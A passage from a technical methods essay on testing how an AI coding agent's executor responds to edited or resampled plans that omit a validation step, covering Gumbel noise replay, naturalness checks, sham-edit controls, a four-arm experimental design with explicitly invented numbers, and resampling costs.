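The pairing also depends on the assumption that tokens are sampled with Gumbel noise. Other samplers would pick each token just as often but pair the texts differently, and we can't tell from any amount of ordinary output which pairing is right. Ravfogel and colleagues justify Gumbel noise mainly by its long use in research on decision-making.

Inferred noise is less useful if the planner didn't write the original plan. If the model gave a token very low probability, the noise must be very large for that token to be selected, and that noise can force the same token into the new text whether or not it fits. McNichols and colleagues found that a model without special training gave low probability to student writing, so the noise they inferred wasn't very useful. A developer's handwritten plan could cause the same problem.

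They also added a setting, β, that multiplies the noise. Higher values keep the text closer to the original. The table shows how noise replay affected Llama's summaries.

| Training | Similarity without and with replay | Agreement with requested score, without and with replay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 → 0.56 | 0.18 → 0.17 |
| On student writing | 0.38 → 0.80 | 0.15 → −0.03 |
| On student writing, then on pairs of better and worse matches | 0.32 → 0.39 | 0.69 → 0.67 |

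After training on student writing alone, the model's output stayed very close to the original and the requested change disappeared. A tester who replays noise could similarly get back a plan that still contains the validation step. β also affects naturalness. Multiplying the noise by a β of 0.1, the value used for the summaries, has the same effect over many draws as lowering the sampling temperature to a tenth of its usual value, so the planner writes much less varied plans than it normally would.

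In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) extend noise replay from a text to a whole agent run. Their agent configured a simulated mobile-phone base station from a written request. To predict what would have happened under a different request, they replayed the agent's noise and inferred the random conditions in the network. Their average error in predicting data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the whole system from scratch.

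Reusing the saved noise helps someone who wants to know about one particular run. A tester can estimate an average effect from independent runs, although shared noise may reduce the number needed. Reusing noise is likely to help less with a coding agent, because two different plans soon lead to different commands, and the saved noise then applies to unrelated words. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and Du, 2025) argues that a token's meaning depends on its context, so token-level counterfactuals for agents can be biased or meaningless. The paper proposes working with high-level features of an action instead. For a plan, such a feature could be whether it includes any validation.

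### Checking whether a plan is natural

However testers make the plans, they should compare them with natural plans that also lack the step. Suppose the planner leaves out validation in 4 percent of its plans. The surprisal at the point where such a plan ends without validation is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2 nats. A comparison with ordinary plans would treat this surprisal as a sign of unnaturalness, even in a perfectly natural plan.

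The log probability of the whole plan is the easiest check, but it can hide a local problem. Suppose a 200-token plan has a total surprisal of about 100 nats, and natural plans commonly vary by 10 nats in either direction. If a reference to a missing test adds 5 nats, the tester would notice it only by also looking at individual tokens.

A plan can also be too probable. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a surprise of 51 nats. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and a surprise of 67 nats. Similarly, a plan made from the most likely word at every point may be more probable than anything the planner normally writes. Testers should choose plans whose surprise is within the planner's usual range, rather than the most probable plans. Even that may not be enough, because in Macar and colleagues' experiment, sentences written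 with the help of log probabilities still had weaker effects than resampled ones.

Another check is to train a classifier to tell edited plans from natural ones. Both sets must lack the step, or the classifier will just learn to spot its absence. It should also be tested on tasks it hasn't seen. Its balanced accuracy gives a minimum for the total variation distance between the two sets:

TV ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

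If the classifier is right 80 percent of the time, the distance is at least 0.6, so the theoretical error bound can't rule out an error of 0.6. The actual error may still be small, because the classifier could be relying on a stray space that has no effect on the executor. A score of 50 percent doesn't prove that the edited plans are natural either, since a better classifier might distinguish them from natural ones.

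The executor's entropy as it reads the plan can reveal conflicts that don't show up in the planner's probabilities. But entropy can also rise without a conflict, because a plan with fewer instructions leaves more choices open. The fair comparison is again with natural plans that lack the step. A change can look ordinary and still work through the wrong mechanism, as Liu and Chen found with patched activations, so a control group is still necessary even when an edited plan passes all these checks.

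### Controls for the editing process

A sham edit puts a plan through the same process as a real edit but leaves its instructions unchanged. If the tester makes real edits by deleting a line in a text editor and loading the plan back into the agent, they make a sham edit by deleting the line, retyping it and loading the plan the same way. If a model makes the real edits, the tester asks it to rewrite a plan without changing any instruction. Any difference between sham-edited and untouched plans comes from the process, such as from lost formatting or duplicated markers.

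A sham edit can't reproduce the gap that a real deletion leaves. To measure how the executor reacts to such gaps, the tester can delete a step that is unrelated to validation but leaves a similar gap. If the executor then validates more or less often, it is reacting to something other than a missing validation instruction.

Mehta and Datta list further controls that would help isolate a plan's content, though they did not run them:

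- Paraphrases show how much the wording matters. If validation rates vary as much between paraphrases as between plans with and without the step, the wording alone could explain the result.
- Filler of the same length as the deleted text keeps the later tokens in their original positions.
- A shuffled plan keeps the vocabulary but scrambles the plan.

These controls have side effects. Von Recum and colleagues' paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, irrelevant text lowered agents' scores in Xu and colleagues' tests, and a shuffled plan may be more unnatural than the edit it is meant to control for. Several controls that give the same result are much better evidence than any one of them.

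Mehta and Datta also warn that the side effects of removing a plan can cancel one another as well as add up. The effect of the plan's content could therefore be larger than the measured difference.

The arms should be identical apart from the intended change, because a one-sided edit like Mehta and Datta's can create a difference by itself. For a coding agent, the plans should appear in the same turn and template, and the agent should have the same tools and sampling settings. The tester should also alternate between the arms instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that an update to the model or software affects all of them.

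### A four-arm example with invented numbers

The smallest useful design has four arms, one for each combination of two kinds of content and two ways of producing the plan. Suppose a tester runs each arm 200 times and records whether the executor validates its patch.

| | Plan includes validation | Plan leaves it out | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural plans | 0.80 (sampled) | 0.20 (resampled) | 0.60 |
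| Edited plans | 0.76 (sham edit) | 0.45 (manual edit) | 0.31 |

The top row shows the estimated natural contrast, and the bottom row compares two edit responses. The manual edit has an effect of 0.31, about half the natural effect of 0.60, which leaves a difference of 0.29.

For independent runs, the standard error of this difference depends on the rate p in each arm and the number of runs n:

SE = √[Σ p(1 − p) / n] = √[(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.1824 + 0.2475) / 200] ≈ 0.06

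A 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.17 to 0.41, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, the runs may not be independent. Each arm might, for example, use only 20 tasks, running each one ten times, with different tasks in each arm. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the standard error rises to about 0.12, so the interval barely excludes zero. Using the same tasks in all four arms would recover some precision, because differences between tasks would partly cancel.

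Most of the difference in the table comes from the plans that lack the step. Among these, the executor's validation rate was 0.25 higher with edited plans than with resampled ones. Sham editing lowered the rate by only 0.04, which could easily be chance, so the editing process itself had little effect.

Those 25 points have two likely explanations. The executor may have noticed the gap in the manually edited plans and restored the step, or the resampled plans may have discouraged validation in other ways, for example by treating the bug as trivial. We can't distinguish between these explanations using only the four arms.

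A fifth arm could help, in which the tester adds a validation step to the resampled plans that lack one and runs them again. If validation rises to about 0.76, the rest of the text probably wasn't lowering the rate by much, and repair becomes the better explanation. If it rises only to 0.50, the other differences matter. The added step is a manual edit, so the fair comparison is with the sham-edited plans. Reading the runs also helps, since an executor that repairs a plan may write that it should rerun the test from step 2.

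Other results would call for other conclusions. These figures are also invented.

| Natural, with step | Sham edit, with step | Resampled, without | Manual edit, without | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.22 | The manual edit is a good substitute for a natural plan. |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | The executor validates whether or not the plan says so. |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | The editing process disrupts the executor, and the step has little effect. |
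| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.30 | The deletion does harm that natural omissions don't. |

The third row shows why the sham edit is worth running. A tester who compared only the original plan with the edited one would report an effect of 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32, nearly all of it from the editing process. In the fourth row, the executor may have broken down after the deletion, or it may have interpreted the gap to mean that the user didn't want any validation. Counting malformed commands separately would help distinguish these explanations.

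The arms' averages can also match because opposite errors cancel, for example if the executor repairs the edited plan on some tasks and breaks down on others. The tester should therefore compare the arms within groups of similar tasks before deciding that the edit is harmless.

### The cost and limits of resampling

If the planner leaves out validation in 4 percent of its plans, collecting 200 such plans takes about 200 / 0.04 = 5,000 draws. Plans are short compared with agent runs, so this may still take less compute than the 800 runs in the four arms. Measuring the effect of every step in every plan would take far more. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence of a model's reasoning and name the compute required as the method's main limitation.

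The omission rate may also vary widely between tasks, even if it averages 4 percent. Suppose the planner omits validation from 7.5 percent of plans for easy bugs and 0.5 percent of plans for hard ones, and that the two kinds of bug are equally common. About 94 percent of the plans that pass the filter will be for easy bugs. If executors validate less on easy bugs anyway, omitting the step from the plan will seem to have a larger effect than it does. To get 100 such plans for each kind of bug, the tester would need to draw about 1,300 plans for easy bugs and 20,000 for hard ones.

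Filtering errors matter most when the omission is rare. Suppose the filter keeps every plan that lacks the validation step but also keeps 2 percent of the plans that include it, perhaps because the step is worded as "make sure the problem is gone" with no mention of a test. For every 100 draws, the filter keeps about 4 plans without the step and 1.9 with it, so about a third of the collection still includes validation. If the executor validates 80 percent of the time with those plans, the validation rate for the "without" arm rises from 0.20 to about 0.39. The natural effect then appears to be 0.41 instead of 0.60.

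Automatic filters also need a sensible threshold. Macar and colleagues counted a resampled sentence as different if its similarity to the original was below the median. This rule always labels about half of the samples as different, even when they all have nearly the same meaning. With only 200 plans, the tester can read every one that passes the filter.

Resampling can't produce a plan that the planner never writes. If all 1,000 sampled plans include a validation step, the true rate of omitting it is probably below 0.3 percent, but it may not be zero. The tester could keep sampling, use plans written by developers, or tell the planner to leave the step out. The last two options don't test how the model responds to the planner's own omissions, so the tester should report where the plans came from.

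### Training the executor on counterfactual plans

Another approach is to train the executor on both kinds of plan until neither is unfamiliar. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with simulated robots in *Reasoning as a Distribution*. Each plan is a short list of numbers, rather than text, that represents a decision such as which object to pick up. They measured how much the plan steered the robot by comparing its actions under plans for opposite choices.

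They expected a plan to influence the robot only if it contained information that the robot couldn't get from the scene, and they defined a redundancy score for this:

R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

Here y is the decision, c is the robot's internal representation of the scene and its instruction, and m is the number of options. H(y | c) is the average log loss of a separate predictor that predicts the decision from c. If R is close to 1, the scene and instruction nearly determine the decision. If R is 0, the predictor does no better than random guessing.

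In one task, the robot could move either of two bowls. When the training examples came from the robot's own habitual behavior, the redundancy score was 0.47 and the steering effect was +0.19. Cercola and colleagues replaced those examples with counterfactual pairs, in which the same scene led to either choice. Redundancy fell to 0.00 and the steering effect rose to +0.65, pooled over six matched pairs of training runs. With intermediate mixtures of examples, steering rose steadily as redundancy fell.

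The direction of this result is well supported, but its size is less certain. None of the four measured effects matched the size the researchers had predicted, and connecting the plan to the robot lowered the robot's rate of successful grasps by 0.274 even without redundancy.

The +0.65 and the +0.19 also come from different robots. Training on the counterfactual pairs made both choices familiar, but it also taught the robot that it needed the plan to know what to do. A coding agent trained on matched plans with and without validation, along with runs that followed each, would probably follow edited plans more closely too. That would show how far training can make an agent depend on its plan, but not how much of the original agent's response to an edited plan was due to the plan being unnatural.
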